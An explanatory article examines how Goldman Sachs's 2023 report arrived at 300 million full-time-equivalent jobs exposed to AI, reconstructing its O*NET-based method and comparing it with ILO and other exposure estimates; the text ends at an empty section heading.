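# How Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI exposes the equivalent of 300 million jobs to automation

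## What did the report claim, and what data did it use?

Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made the technology familiar to the public, and economists soon began to ask how much paid work it could do. In one of the best-known answers, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Exposure here means the share of an occupation's work that the economists judged AI could do, after weighting the different parts of the work, so the figure is not a forecast of job losses.

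The estimate appeared on Sunday 26 March 2023 in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, an issue of the bank's Global Economics Analyst series. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani signed the text. The cover also lists Giovanni Pierdomenico and Jan Hatzius, who led the team, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*. The team wrote for investors, and the cover carries a notice that readers should treat the research as only one factor in an investment decision. According to the disclosures at the back, the bank bases its analysts' pay partly on its own profitability and bars them from owning securities in the areas they cover.

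This helps explain why the report's subject, as its title indicates, is growth, though it doesn't count against the arithmetic. The jobs estimate was a step towards a forecast that widespread AI adoption could raise annual US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points for ten years and eventually add 7% to annual global GDP.

All the results applied only if generative AI "delivers on its promised capabilities", and the economists did not put a probability on that condition. They also gave no date by which AI would be doing the work counted in the jobs estimate. Hatzius and colleagues left their findings out of the bank's baseline economic forecasts "at this time" because AI's capability and adoption were so uncertain. In a later Goldman Sachs article, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, the same two economists based a forecast on the finding that AI could automate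 around a quarter of work in advanced economies.

### The headline figures

The 2023 report contains several headline numbers, and they do not all count the same thing.

| Figure | What it counts | Where |
|---|---|---|
| About two-thirds | Occupations with some degree of exposure | US |
| 25% | Work, weighted by employment | US |
| 24% | Work, weighted by employment | Euro area |
| 18% | Work, weighted by employment | World |
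| 300 million | Full-time-equivalent jobs | World |
| 7% | Workers in "substituted" jobs (exposure of at least 50%) | US |
| 63% | Workers in "complemented" jobs (exposure of 10–49%) | US |
| 30% | Workers in "unaffected" jobs (exposure of 0–9%) | US |

These counts can differ widely. Suppose an economy has 100 full-time workers: ten clerks whose work is 50% exposed, fifty teachers whose work is 30% exposed, and forty cleaners whose work is not exposed. The first figure, the share of occupations with some exposure, is two-thirds. The exposed work equals the work of 5 clerks and 15 teachers, or 20% of the total. That is 20 full-time-equivalent jobs, although AI could not do the whole of anybody's job. By the bank's thresholds, 10% of the workers are in substituted jobs, 50% in complemented jobs and 40% in unaffected ones. If twenty of the teachers became cleaners, the share of exposed work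 would fall to 14%, but the share of exposed occupations would stay at two-thirds because it doesn't depend on how many people work in each.

The economists sometimes confused jobs with occupations. On the cover, they wrote that two-thirds of current "jobs" in the US and Europe had some exposure. In the body of the report, the two-thirds are US "occupations", and *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, Goldman Sachs' summary for the general public, also uses "occupations". The difference is small for the US, where 70% of workers (the 7% plus the 63%) are in occupations with an exposure of 10% or more. The cover's statement that AI could "substitute up to one-fourth of current work" could mislead readers more. That quarter is an amount of work spread across a great many jobs, and only 7% of US workers are in the class that the economists called likely to be substituted.

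### How O\*NET describes an occupation

To estimate how much of each job AI could do, the economists used job descriptions from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that covers more than 900 occupations. *A Database for a Changing Economy*, the National Research Council's 2010 review of O\*NET, notes that a single occupation, such as commercial aircraft pilot, can include many different jobs. These jobs all share one set of ratings, so the data leaves out differences between one pilot's work and another's.

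The ratings come mainly from people who do the work. O\*NET's *Supporting Statement B* explains that the organisers sample workplaces and then workers within them. The workers fill in a standard questionnaire on paper or online, though for some occupations a panel of experts in the occupation answers instead. The Department of Labor says the survey covers about 200 occupations a year, so a full round takes between four and five years. Most of the ratings available in March 2023 must therefore have described work as people did it before ChatGPT existed.

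O\*NET describes work at several levels of detail, and the Goldman Sachs economists used a coarse one, the work activity. O\*NET OnLine's *Browse by Work Activities* defines work activities as "general types of job behaviors occurring on multiple jobs", such as "Getting Information", "Selling or Influencing Others" and "Handling and Moving Objects". The same list applies to every occupation, so a judgment that AI can do a given activity carries over to hundreds of occupations. O\*NET's "tasks" are much narrower and belong to particular occupations, such as conducting blood typing and antibody screening. Hatzius and colleagues used the word loosely when they wrote that AI could automate a quarter of "work tasks", because they built the estimate from work activities.

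Each activity in each occupation has two ratings. Importance, on a scale from 1 to 5, measures how much the activity matters to the occupation. Level measures how demanding the job's version of the activity is. O\*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* illustrates the difference with an example from the part of the database that covers skills. Speaking is important for both lawyers and paralegals, but lawyers need a higher level of it because they may have to argue before a judge and jury. When converted to a common scale of 0 to 100, the level is 70 for lawyers and 54 for paralegals.

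The level scale gives examples at its lower end, middle and upper end, because a number such as 4 means little to a worker filling in a form. For "Getting Information", level 2 is following a standard blueprint, level 4 is reviewing a budget, and level 6 is studying international tax laws. Each activity has its own examples. Level 4 for "Monitoring Processes, Materials, or Surroundings" is testing electrical circuits, and the method doesn't guarantee that this is as hard as reviewing a budget, for a person or a machine.

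Two examples illustrate the kind of ratings the economists used. In a sample from O\*NET's *Work Activities* file dated July 2017, executive secretaries and executive administrative assistants rated "Getting Information" 4.50 for importance and 4.33 for level. In a 2025 sample from the same file, experts on marine engineers and naval architects rated it 4.22 for importance and 5.17 for level. These are averages over small groups of about 46 secretaries and 18 experts. The economists' baseline assumed that AI could do the activities they had chosen up to level 4. The 95% confidence interval for the secretaries' level runs from 3.65 to 5.00, so the true average could fall on either side of that cutoff. Neither importance nor level measures time, so an activity can rate high on both and still take up little of the week.

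Hatzius and colleagues gave the number of work activities in O\*NET as 39, but O\*NET OnLine lists 41. The list already had 41 in 2021, when *O\*NET Level Scale Anchor Updates*, by Crawford, Reeder and colleagues, counted 123 level examples for work activities, three for each. The National Center for O\*NET Development's *Data Dictionary* (2026) gives the current file 73,308 rows, which matches two ratings for each of 41 activities in 894 occupations. The economists did not explain the lower number. All 13 activities they classed as exposed are on O\*NET's list, so if 39 was a miscount, it did not affect the result. If they left two activities out of the calculation, the omission would slightly raise the exposed share of work in any occupation that involves either one.

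The economists' appendix also labels the level scale "1-7", but O\*NET's table of scales gives a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 7. Crawford and colleagues also describe the questionnaire's scale as having seven points, which partly excuses the label. Level 4 is the exact midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7, but it is slightly above the midpoint of O\*NET's scale. O\*NET OnLine standardizes a rating by subtracting the minimum, dividing by the length of the scale and multiplying by 100, so level 4 becomes (4 − 0) / (7 − 0) × 100, or about 57. The label doesn't change the ratings or which of them fall below 4.

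The level examples date from the mid-1990s. In 2021, Crawford and colleagues updated 32 of the 123 examples for work activities, partly because the technology in them had aged. The lowest example for "Analyzing Data or Information" changed from determining the location of a lost order to skimming a short article for its main point. Goldman Sachs printed the new wording, but workers who rated their jobs before the revision had seen the old examples. The mismatch is probably small, because five analysts checked the wholly rewritten examples against their old places on the scale, and the three examples for "Getting Information" did not change.

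### The other datasets

O\*NET describes the content of occupations but cannot supply the number of people in each, and it covers only the United States. Four other sources filled the gaps:

- The US Occupational Employment and Wage Survey supplies the number of people who work in each American occupation, which the economists used as weights.
- ESCO, a European database of occupations and skills, extends the analysis to more than 2,000 occupations.
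- ISCO, the international classification of occupations to which ESCO is linked, provides the common headings under which American estimates and European employment figures can meet.
- The Labour Force Survey of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, supplies the number of people in each group of occupations in the euro area.

Neither these four sources nor O\*NET contains information about what AI can do, so the economists supplied that part of the estimate themselves.

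### From ratings to 300 million jobs

The calculation runs as follows:

1. Take from O\*NET the importance and level of each work activity in each of more than 900 US occupations.
2. Class 13 work activities as exposed to AI, and assume that AI can do them up to level 4.
3. Calculate each occupation's exposure as an average over its essential work, weighted by importance and complexity, and assume that AI cannot automate occupations in which people spend a significant share of their time outdoors or in physical labour.
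4. Weight the occupations by their share of US employment, which gives 25% of US work.
5. Match the occupation estimates to the ISCO classification and weight them by euro-area employment, which gives 24% of euro-area work.
6. Extend the US and European estimates to other countries, adjusting for each country's mix of industries and assuming no effect on agriculture in emerging economies, which gives 18% of work worldwide.
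7. Express the exposed work worldwide as full-time-equivalent jobs, which gives 300 million.

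## How did the authors decide that AI could do a quarter of US work?

Goldman Sachs reached the 25% figure by judging which work activities AI could do, how difficult a version of each it could handle, and which jobs to exclude as too physical.

### The 13 activities

Hatzius and colleagues chose the activities after reviewing the literature on the likely uses of generative AI. They did not say which literature they reviewed, or why they chose some activities and not others. Their appendix gives O\*NET's examples of each chosen activity at different levels of difficulty, shortened here.

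| Work activity | Example at level 4 | Example at level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting Information | Review a budget | Study international tax laws |
| Monitoring Processes, Materials, or Surroundings | Test electrical circuits | Check on a patient in critical care |
| Identifying Objects, Actions, and Events | Judge whether food suits an event | Determine how a virus reacts to a new drug |
| Estimating the Quantifiable Characteristics of Products, Events, or Information | Estimate transport delays from bad weather | Estimate the size of resource deposits under the oceans |
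| Processing Information | Calculate adjustments for insurance claims | Compile data for a complex scientific report |
| Evaluating Information to Determine Compliance with Standards | Check a complicated insurance claim against the policy | Rule on a complicated motion in court |
| Analyzing Data or Information | Work out the interest cost of financing a building | Analyze the cost of care at all US hospitals |
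| Updating and Using Relevant Knowledge | Track changes in repair procedures for SUVs | Learn about a complex, fast-changing technology |
| Scheduling Work and Activities | Prepare a large store's staff schedule | Schedule a conference with parallel sessions |
| Organizing, Planning, and Prioritizing Work | Adjust a to-do list as demands change | Plan multiple tasks several months ahead |
| Documenting/Recording Information | Document the results of a crime scene investigation | Maintain records of satellite use |
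| Interpreting the Meaning of Information for Others | Interpret how foreign tax laws apply to US exports | Interpret a complex physics experiment for the public |
| Performing Administrative Activities | Complete a small business's tax forms | Direct benefits at a large computer sales firm |

The appendix also lists things AI might do under each heading, such as summarizing earlier research or drafting replies to emails. The economists did not report testing an AI model on any of these tasks. They cited general tests as evidence of progress, noting that AI had passed human benchmarks in image classification and reading comprehension, and that OpenAI's new model GPT-4 scored 150 points higher than its predecessor on the SAT, the American college admissions test.

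The economists also got the technology partly wrong. In an overview chart, they describe generative AI as two "adversarial" neural networks, one producing output and the other trying to tell it from human work. That is an older method of generating images. ChatGPT uses a language model that was trained to predict the next piece of text and then trained further on human feedback. The calculation doesn't use the mistaken description, but the economists relied on their understanding of what the technology could do when they chose the activities.

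The single difficulty cap, set at level 4 in the baseline, is likely to be too strict for some activities and too generous for others, because O\*NET's levels reflect how demanding work is for people. Explaining a physics experiment to the public is at level 6, although it requires only words, which chatbots handle well. Testing a car's transmission is at level 2 of "Identifying Objects, Actions, and Events", although it usually needs somebody to handle the equipment.

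### The weighted average

The economists did not publish the formula for their "importance- and complexity-weighted average of essential work tasks". The following is a reconstruction, in which "complexity" means O\*NET's level rating:

> Exposed share = (sum of importance × level for the chosen activities at or below level 4) ÷ (sum of importance × level for all activities)

Take an invented occupation with five activities.

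| Activity | Among the 13? | Importance | Level | Importance × level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Yes | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Processing information | Yes | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Documenting information | Yes | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Making decisions | No | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Assisting others | No | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The weights of the three chosen activities add up to 37 and those of all five add up to 69, so the exposed share is 37/69, or 54%. If workers had rated processing information at level 5, it would exceed the cap and no longer count as exposed, while its weight in the total would rise to 20. Exposure would fall to 21/73, or 29%.

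That sudden drop seems unreasonable, because a job that requires an activity at level 5 surely includes easier work of the same kind. The researcher Andy Matuschak raised this problem in *Will generative AI cause catastrophic economic dislocation?*, his notes on the report. O\*NET gives market research analysts a level of 5.35 for "Getting Information", so on a strict reading none of that work would count as exposed. The economists may instead have counted such activities in part, up to level 4. Processing information would then contribute 4 × 4 = 16 of its 20 points, and the invented occupation's exposure would be 37/73, or 51%.

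The economists also did not say how important an activity had to be to count as "essential", or how they combined the two ratings.

### Results for the US

The economists did not say how much time outdoors or in physical labour ruled an occupation out. Most occupations with some exposure had between 25% and 50% of their workload exposed.

The results varied widely between groups of occupations, which the charts call "industries". Office and administrative support scored highest, at 46%, followed by legal occupations at 44% and architecture and engineering at 37%. Computer and mathematical occupations scored 29%. The lowest scores were 6% for construction, 4% for installation, maintenance and repair, and 1% for the cleaning and maintenance of buildings and grounds. The 28% score for farming, fishing and forestry, the same as for healthcare practitioners, looks odd because much of the work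 is physical and outdoors. The economists did not explain why the exclusion had so little effect there.

They also varied their assumptions. In its growth forecasts, which use the same scenarios, the report gives a cap of 2 for the weakest AI and 6 for the strongest. The caps for the scenarios in between are presumably 3 and 5.

| Scenario | Difficulty cap | Exposed share of US work |
|---|---|---|
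| Much less powerful AI | 2 | 14% |
| Slightly less powerful AI | 3 (presumed) | 20% |
| Baseline | 4 | 25% |
| Slightly more powerful AI | 5 (presumed) | 26% |
| Much more powerful AI | 6 | 27% |
| Physical and outdoor jobs included | 4 (presumed) | 35% |

These results suggest that the economists gave partial credit to activities above the cap. With a cap of 2 and no partial credit, the invented occupation would have no exposure, because all its activities are rated above 2. With partial credit, its exposure would be 22/69, or 32%, a little over half its original score. The economists' US figure fell by a similar proportion, from 25% to 14%. Partial credit would also explain why raising the cap from 4 to 6 added so little, since an activity rated 5 would already have contributed four-fifths of its weight in the baseline.

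Raising the cap above the baseline matters less than the other two judgments. Raising it by two levels adds 2 percentage points, while including physical and outdoor jobs adds 10. The list of activities limits exposure however high the cap is set. If all 41 of O\*NET's work activities carried equal weight, the 13 on the list would make up 32% of every job, however capable AI became. In the invented occupation, raising the cap to 6 alone changes nothing, but also adding "making decisions" to the list raises exposure from 54% to 83% (57/69).

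The 35% scenario is also narrower than its label, which refers to AI and robotics automating physical tasks. The only change the economists described was lifting the exclusion. None of the 13 activities is physical labour. For example, "Handling and Moving Objects" is not among them. Unless the economists added activities without saying so, the extra 10 percentage points come from work such as keeping records and getting information in jobs that are otherwise physical.

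### Was the estimate conservative?

Hatzius and colleagues called their range of 15–35% consistent with earlier studies but "on the conservative side". They compared their 25% with five other estimates for the US, which ranged from 23% to 47%, with four higher than their own. They attributed the gap mainly to their focus on generative AI, since some of the other studies included robotics.

The six figures in the chart don't all measure the same thing, although the chart presents them all as shares of full-time-equivalent employment. The highest comes from the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that 47% of US workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026), Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not, then used nine O\*NET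 ratings of skills that were hard for machines, such as persuasion and finger dexterity, to predict the probability of full automation for 702 occupations.

They counted an occupation as high-risk if that probability was above 70%, and the 47% includes every worker in those occupations. The Goldman Sachs figure instead adds up parts of jobs. The bank's closest equivalent is the 7% of workers in "substituted" jobs, although that category is based on half the work being exposed, rather than on a high probability of losing all of it. Comparing 25% with 47% therefore doesn't show that the bank's economists were cautious.

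### What people use AI for

Records of how people use AI are a better test of the 13 activities. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 200,000 conversations between Americans and Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. They used a language model to match each conversation to O\*NET's work activities and to judge whether the chatbot had completed the task.

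Data on Copilot use supports much of the bank's list. "Getting Information", updating and using knowledge, and interpreting information for others all made up a larger share of Copilot use than of American work. Communicating with people outside the organization did too, though it is not on the list. Copilot did relatively badly at data analysis, which is on the list, but that result applies to a free chatbot in 2024.

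Other evidence suggests larger omissions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of messages in the same way. The five most common activities in work-related messages included "Making Decisions and Solving Problems", "Thinking Creatively" and "Working with Computers", none of which the bank's economists had chosen. Steele and Cruz found that creative thinking and working with computers also ranked high among uses of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

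These omissions may explain why computer and mathematical occupations scored only 29%, below sales at 31% and community and social services at 33%. In the reconstructed formula, an activity that is not on the list counts toward total work but not toward exposed work, so a programmer's time at the computer would lower the score. Tomlinson and colleagues, however, found that computer and mathematical occupations were among those where AI was most applicable. The economists themselves listed writing code and creating original images as uses of generative AI in their overview chart.

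Usage is only an indirect measure of exposure, because people may ask a chatbot for advice on a decision and still do most of the work themselves, and they may not use AI for tasks it could do well. Still, usage is a reason not to leave these activities out entirely. It also casts doubt on the assumption that physical jobs have zero exposure, because Tomlinson and colleagues found that most occupations include some information work. In occupations such as food preparation and repair, they expected AI to assist workers more than to do the work for them.

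### Broad activities and narrow tasks

Activities this broad also obscure differences between jobs. "Processing Information" covers very different work in a hospital and a warehouse, and the bank could distinguish the two only by their ratings. Steele and Cruz encountered this problem when they built their own exposure scores. Their scores based on ChatGPT's use by broad activity ranged only from 27% to 40% across occupations, while those based on Claude's use by narrow task ranged from 5% to 62%.

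The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of scores came from different products and used different assumptions. The activity scores also seem to contain an error, since Steele and Cruz said they assigned no activity more than 30%, and an average cannot exceed its largest component. Still, the Goldman Sachs results are similarly bunched, with 13 of the 22 groups of occupations scoring between 26% and 37%.

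Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, took the narrower approach in *GPTs are GPTs*, also released in March 2023. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could halve the time needed for each of more than 19,000 O\*NET tasks without lowering quality. They sorted the tasks into those with no exposure, those that a language model could speed up on its own, and those that would need extra software or image processing.

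This method defines exposure clearly, which the bank's does not, and it can separate a programmer's coding from the same programmer's meetings. Like the bank's method, it relied on judgment rather than trials of the tasks. Its results also depend heavily on how much tasks that need extra software or image processing count towards exposure. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) varied this weight while keeping the task ratings the same. When these tasks didn't count, 5.5 million US workers were in occupations with an exposure above 50%. The number rose to 36.2 million when the tasks counted half, as Eloundou and colleagues preferred, and to 74.1 million when they counted fully.

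The bank's economists never stated how they treated work that AI could do only when connected to a company's own systems. Several of their examples are of this kind, such as monitoring a factory's sensors and managing work calendars. They appear to have counted such work in full, which would make their estimate less cautious than it looks.

Judgments about individual tasks can also change a lot. When Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer AI models rate the tasks again, with updated definitions and an adjustment for actual use of Claude, court reporters' exposure fell from 96% to 21% and paralegals' rose from 53% to 86%. The ranking of occupations stayed broadly similar, so the individual scores are less reliable than the overall pattern.

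### The difficulty cap in 2026

AI has advanced so much since 2023 that level 4 now looks too low for at least some of the 13 activities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by how long the tasks that models can complete took human testers. In its original results, that length doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's tests focus on skills used in AI research and do not follow O\*NET's scale, but a model that can complete long programming tasks can plausibly do much of a level-6 job such as analyzing the cost of care at every US hospital.

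The evidence is weaker for level-6 work that depends on judgment, such as ruling on a complicated motion in court. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even if AI could now do all 13 activities at level 6, the exposed share of US work would rise only from 25% to 27% under the bank's method. Most of the programming in METR's tests would probably fall under "Working with Computers", which the method does not count at any level.

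## How did a quarter of US work become 300 million jobs worldwide?

The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so a quarter of its work amounts to about 40 million full-time jobs. The other 260 million or so are in countries about which the Goldman Sachs economists had less information. Most of that figure comes from an extrapolation they described in two sentences.

### The euro area

Hatzius and colleagues reached their euro-area figure of 24% by matching their occupation scores to European employment data. Clerical support workers scored 45%, professionals 34%, technicians 31% and managers 29%. Scores were lower for service and sales workers (15%), machine operators (7%) and craft workers such as builders and mechanics (4%).

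The European figure of 24% is probably not independent confirmation of the American 25%. The economists also drew on ESCO, the European occupation database, but they described reusing the US scores and mentioned no separate scoring of European work. If they did only that, they assumed that a Spanish bookkeeper has the same exposure as an American one, and the two totals differ mainly because the regions have different mixes of jobs.

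Suppose clerks score 45% and craft workers 4% in both regions. A region split evenly between the two has an exposure of 24.5%, and one with 48% clerks has 23.7%. The similar totals are evidence that the regions have similar mixes of occupations, not that the scores are right. Any error in the American scores, such as the omission of computer work, would carry over to Europe. The odd result for farming seems to have carried over, since skilled farm, forestry and fishery workers in the euro area scored 21%, above service and sales workers.

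### The rest of the world

The economists arrived at 18% of work worldwide by adjusting for each country's mix of industries and assuming that AI would have no effect on farming in emerging economies, because farms there differ so much from those in rich countries. In its later article on AI and GDP, Goldman Sachs put the share in emerging economies at 10–20%.

The meaning of "industry" here is unclear because the economists' charts use the word for groups of occupations. If they adjusted for occupations, they assumed that a clerk does the same work in Lagos as in Chicago. If they adjusted for industries in the usual sense, such as finance or manufacturing, they also assumed that a bank or a factory employs the same mix of managers, clerks and manual workers everywhere.

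The assumption that farm work has zero exposure has a large effect. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) puts skilled agricultural work at 0.4% of employment in the United States, 35% in India and 73% in Mozambique. At the euro area's score of 21%, that work alone would add about 7 percentage points to India's exposure and 15 to Mozambique's. Hatzius and colleagues called their assumption conservative, since AI might improve farm logistics and production. For a subsistence farmer, zero seems closer to the truth than 21%. But their reason for the assumption was that production methods differ between rich and poor countries. That applies to shops, workshops and offices too, and they described no similar adjustment for those.

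### Does the same job involve the same work everywhere?

The best evidence on this comes from surveys that ask people what they do at work. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) used such surveys from 46 countries in *Disruption without Dividend?*, a working paper from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. Within the same broad occupations, workers in poorer countries used computers less, did less analytical work and did more routine physical work than workers in rich ones. When they predicted exposure from the work people reported instead of from occupation alone, countries such as Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka ranked lower for exposure, while Japan and Singapore ranked higher. They concluded that the usual method overstates exposure in developing countries.

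The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Many of the surveys in poorer countries covered only cities, and the researchers left out skilled farm workers. The questionnaires also differed, so the researchers had to infer the other kinds of work in those countries from answers about computer use.

Murugan and colleagues kept the assumption that an occupation has the same exposure everywhere, and acknowledged in a footnote that this ignores differences between countries. They suggested that differences among the jobs within each broad occupational category might matter more. Across 141 countries, they found that the share of white-collar workers accounted for 91% of the variation in exposure. This result can't support the assumption, because if each occupation has the same score in every country, only the mix of occupations can make one country more exposed than another.

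Their comparison with actual AI use is more informative. Countries with an exposure score 0.10 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, had about 12 times as much use of Claude per working-age person, and data from OpenAI and Microsoft also showed more use in more exposed countries. This supports the ranking of countries, though richer countries also have better internet access and more money to spend on AI. It provides little evidence about whether the level of exposure is right in any of them.

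Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, dropped the assumption. They used a language model to assess the same 18,797 O\*NET tasks separately for each of 124 countries. The share of tasks with meaningful exposure ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. These figures cannot replace the 18%, because they cover robots and ordinary software as well as AI and depend on a language model's assessment of working conditions in each country. But China's share was higher than every rich country's, which suggests that the error need not always be in the same direction.

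People who do the same work in different countries may not have the same access to AI. Gmyrek and colleagues found that 12% of jobs in Mali were exposed to generative AI, but only about 10% of the people in those jobs had internet access, so only about 1.2% of Mali's workers were both exposed and online. Lack of internet access limits adoption rather than what AI can do, and the Goldman Sachs estimate leaves it out.

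### Why the ILO's figure is higher

The ILO's index of exposure to generative AI appears to give a higher global figure than Goldman Sachs's. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) reports that the index places a quarter of the world's jobs in exposed occupations. The share is 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones.

Goldman Sachs and the ILO count different things. The ILO and Poland's National Research Institute started from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's national classification of occupations. They combined a survey of 1,640 workers with expert reviews and AI modelling to score how far generative AI could automate each task. They then sorted occupations into six categories, based on the average of their task scores and how much those scores varied. They count each job in four of the categories as one exposed job, even if AI could do only a small part of it.

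Gmyrek and colleagues applied the index to 135 countries and found that about 17% of employment was in the two lower exposed categories, where they expected AI mostly to assist workers, and 8% was in the two higher ones. UN News reports that the highest category alone includes 4.7% of women's jobs and 2.4% of men's.

Murugan and colleagues averaged the ILO's scores across each country's workforce. The averages range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, but a score of 0.37 does not mean that AI could do 37% of the country's work. Subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers account for 69% of Burundi's score. Under the bank's farming rule, their work would count as zero, and Burundi's score would fall to about 0.04.

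| Estimate | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues | 18% worldwide | Work, adding up parts of jobs |
| ILO index | About 25% worldwide | Jobs in exposed occupations, each counted in full |
| Murugan and colleagues | 0.14 to 0.37, by country | Average exposure score of the workforce |
| Garg and colleagues | 3.3% to 61.6%, by country | Tasks with meaningful exposure to any form of automation |

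### Full-time equivalents

The last step turns a share of work into a number of jobs:

> Full-time-equivalent jobs exposed = number of full-time workers × average exposure

If 100 full-time workers each have 25% of their work exposed to automation, the total is 25 equivalent jobs. The total would also be 25 if AI could do all the work of 25 of them and none of the work of the other 75, even though the two situations would affect the workers very differently.

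Because Goldman's 300 million is measured in full-time equivalents, it can be compatible with a much larger count of jobs. Bank of America Institute converted the ILO's one-in-four figure into as many as 840 million jobs. If AI could do an average of 36% of the work in each of them, that work would equal about 300 million full-time jobs.

### Half of the world's workers are missing

If 300 million jobs are 18% of the total, the calculation should cover 1.67 billion workers, only about half of the world's workers. Gresser (2023), in *PPI's Trade Fact of the Week*, cited an ILO estimate of 3.602 billion for the world's labour force in 2023. About 208 million of them were unemployed, which leaves 3.39 billion in work. Eighteen percent of that is about 610 million full-time jobs, twice the published figure.

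Hatzius and colleagues did not explain in their text why their figures imply about 1.67 billion workers when the world had 3.39 billion, or say how many workers they included. Rounding cannot account for the gap, because even unrounded figures of 350 million jobs and 17.5% of work would imply only 2 billion workers. Part-time work cannot account for it either. The average working week worldwide is about 41 hours, so a full-time week would have to be about 83 hours for 3.39 billion workers to equal 1.67 billion full-time ones.

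A more likely reason is that the figure covers only some countries. The economists referred to "countries in our coverage" in their forecasts of productivity and GDP, though not in the jobs estimate. Hurst's article *The jobs most affected by generative AI*, which relayed the Financial Times' account of the research, refers to 300 million full-time workers "across major economies". If that description is right, the estimate leaves out about half of the world's workers, although the cover of the bank's report says "globally". This is an inference from the arithmetic and the press coverage, and other explanations are possible. For example, the economists might have dropped farmers in emerging economies from the total instead of counting them as workers with no exposure. That could explain part of the gap, but to explain all of it, those farmers would have to make up half of the world's workforce,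 well above their real share.

If limited coverage is the explanation, the total for the whole world would be higher than 300 million. Most of the missing 1.72 billion workers would probably be in poorer countries. If 10–20% of the missing workers' work were exposed, the range Goldman Sachs later gave for emerging economies, that would add 170 million to 340 million equivalent jobs and bring the world total to roughly 470 million to 640 million. Surveys of what people in poorer countries do at work suggest a total at the lower end of that range or below it.

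### From exposed work to lost jobs

The press soon turned the estimate into a prediction of job losses. Three days after the report came out, Silicon Republic published *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* (2023), a headline that changed exposure into replacement and left out "equivalent". The article said that up to 300 million full-time jobs "could be lost" and that AI could substitute for a quarter of current jobs, where the economists had written "work". Lower down, it reported the economists' view that AI was more likely to complement most jobs than to replace them, which is hard to reconcile with the headline.

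Hurst wrote that AI would affect the duties of 300 million full-time workers, which kept the idea of exposure but treated full-time equivalents as people. That wording probably understates the number of people affected. In the bank's US results, 70% of workers are in occupations with an exposure of at least 10%, but the exposed work adds up to only 25% of the total. At the same ratio, 300 million equivalent jobs would be spread across the jobs of about 840 million people. This matches the figure for the ILO's index only by coincidence, because the two calculations use different thresholds and apparently different numbers of workers.

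Goldman Sachs itself later dropped the word "equivalent". Its article *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) states that "300 million jobs globally are exposed to automation by AI". The article also describes the American 25% as a share of "work hours", although the 2023 method used no data on how long activities take. The global figure has not changed since 2023, and the article does not say how many workers it covers.

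## Does exposed work mean replaced workers?

An exposure score doesn't show how an employer will use the time AI saves. Suppose AI could do 30% of the work of an accounting firm's ten accountants. If the amount of work stays the same, the firm needs only seven. If lower prices bring in 43% more work, it still needs all ten. Hatzius and colleagues acknowledged that the effect on jobs would depend on changes in demand, but they used exposure alone to classify jobs as substituted, complemented or unaffected.

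### The three classes of job

Goldman's economists classified 7% of US workers as substituted (exposure of at least 50%), 63% as complemented (10–49%) and 30% as unaffected (0–9%). They chose the thresholds "for illustration" and offered no evidence that employers start replacing people once AI can do half of their work.

Small changes in the ratings can move a whole occupation from one class to another. In the invented occupation used earlier, raising one activity from level 4 to level 5 cut exposure from 54% to 29%, which would reclassify all its jobs from substituted to complemented. If the economists gave partial credit for work above the difficulty cap, exposure would be 51%, just over the 50% cutoff. Many real occupations are probably close to the cutoff too, because the two most exposed groups, office support and legal work, average 46% and 44%.

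Most of the exposed US work is in jobs that the economists expected AI to complement rather than replace. Even if AI could do everything in the jobs it was expected to replace, they would account for only 7 of the 25 percentage points of exposed work. The jobs expected to be unaffected could add at most 3. That leaves at least 15 points, or 60% of the exposed work, in the complemented jobs.

Hatzius and colleagues nevertheless used the 7% figure in the bank's growth forecast. They assumed that AI would "fully" displace about that share of workers, and that most of them would find new jobs in which they were only slightly less productive. Without any displacement, the forecast gain in annual productivity growth fell from about 1.5 percentage points to 1.2, so the choice of threshold affected the forecast only moderately.

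The bank's economists have since tried to distinguish work in which AI replaces people from work in which it helps them. In Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026), the economist Elsie Peng combined a displacement score with an International Monetary Fund index of how much AI can help people in each occupation without replacing them. Customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI, but designers score higher on the index because their work is less structured and they often have to visit a site. The 2023 method could not distinguish between two occupations in this way if they had the same exposure.

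### Which part of the job AI does

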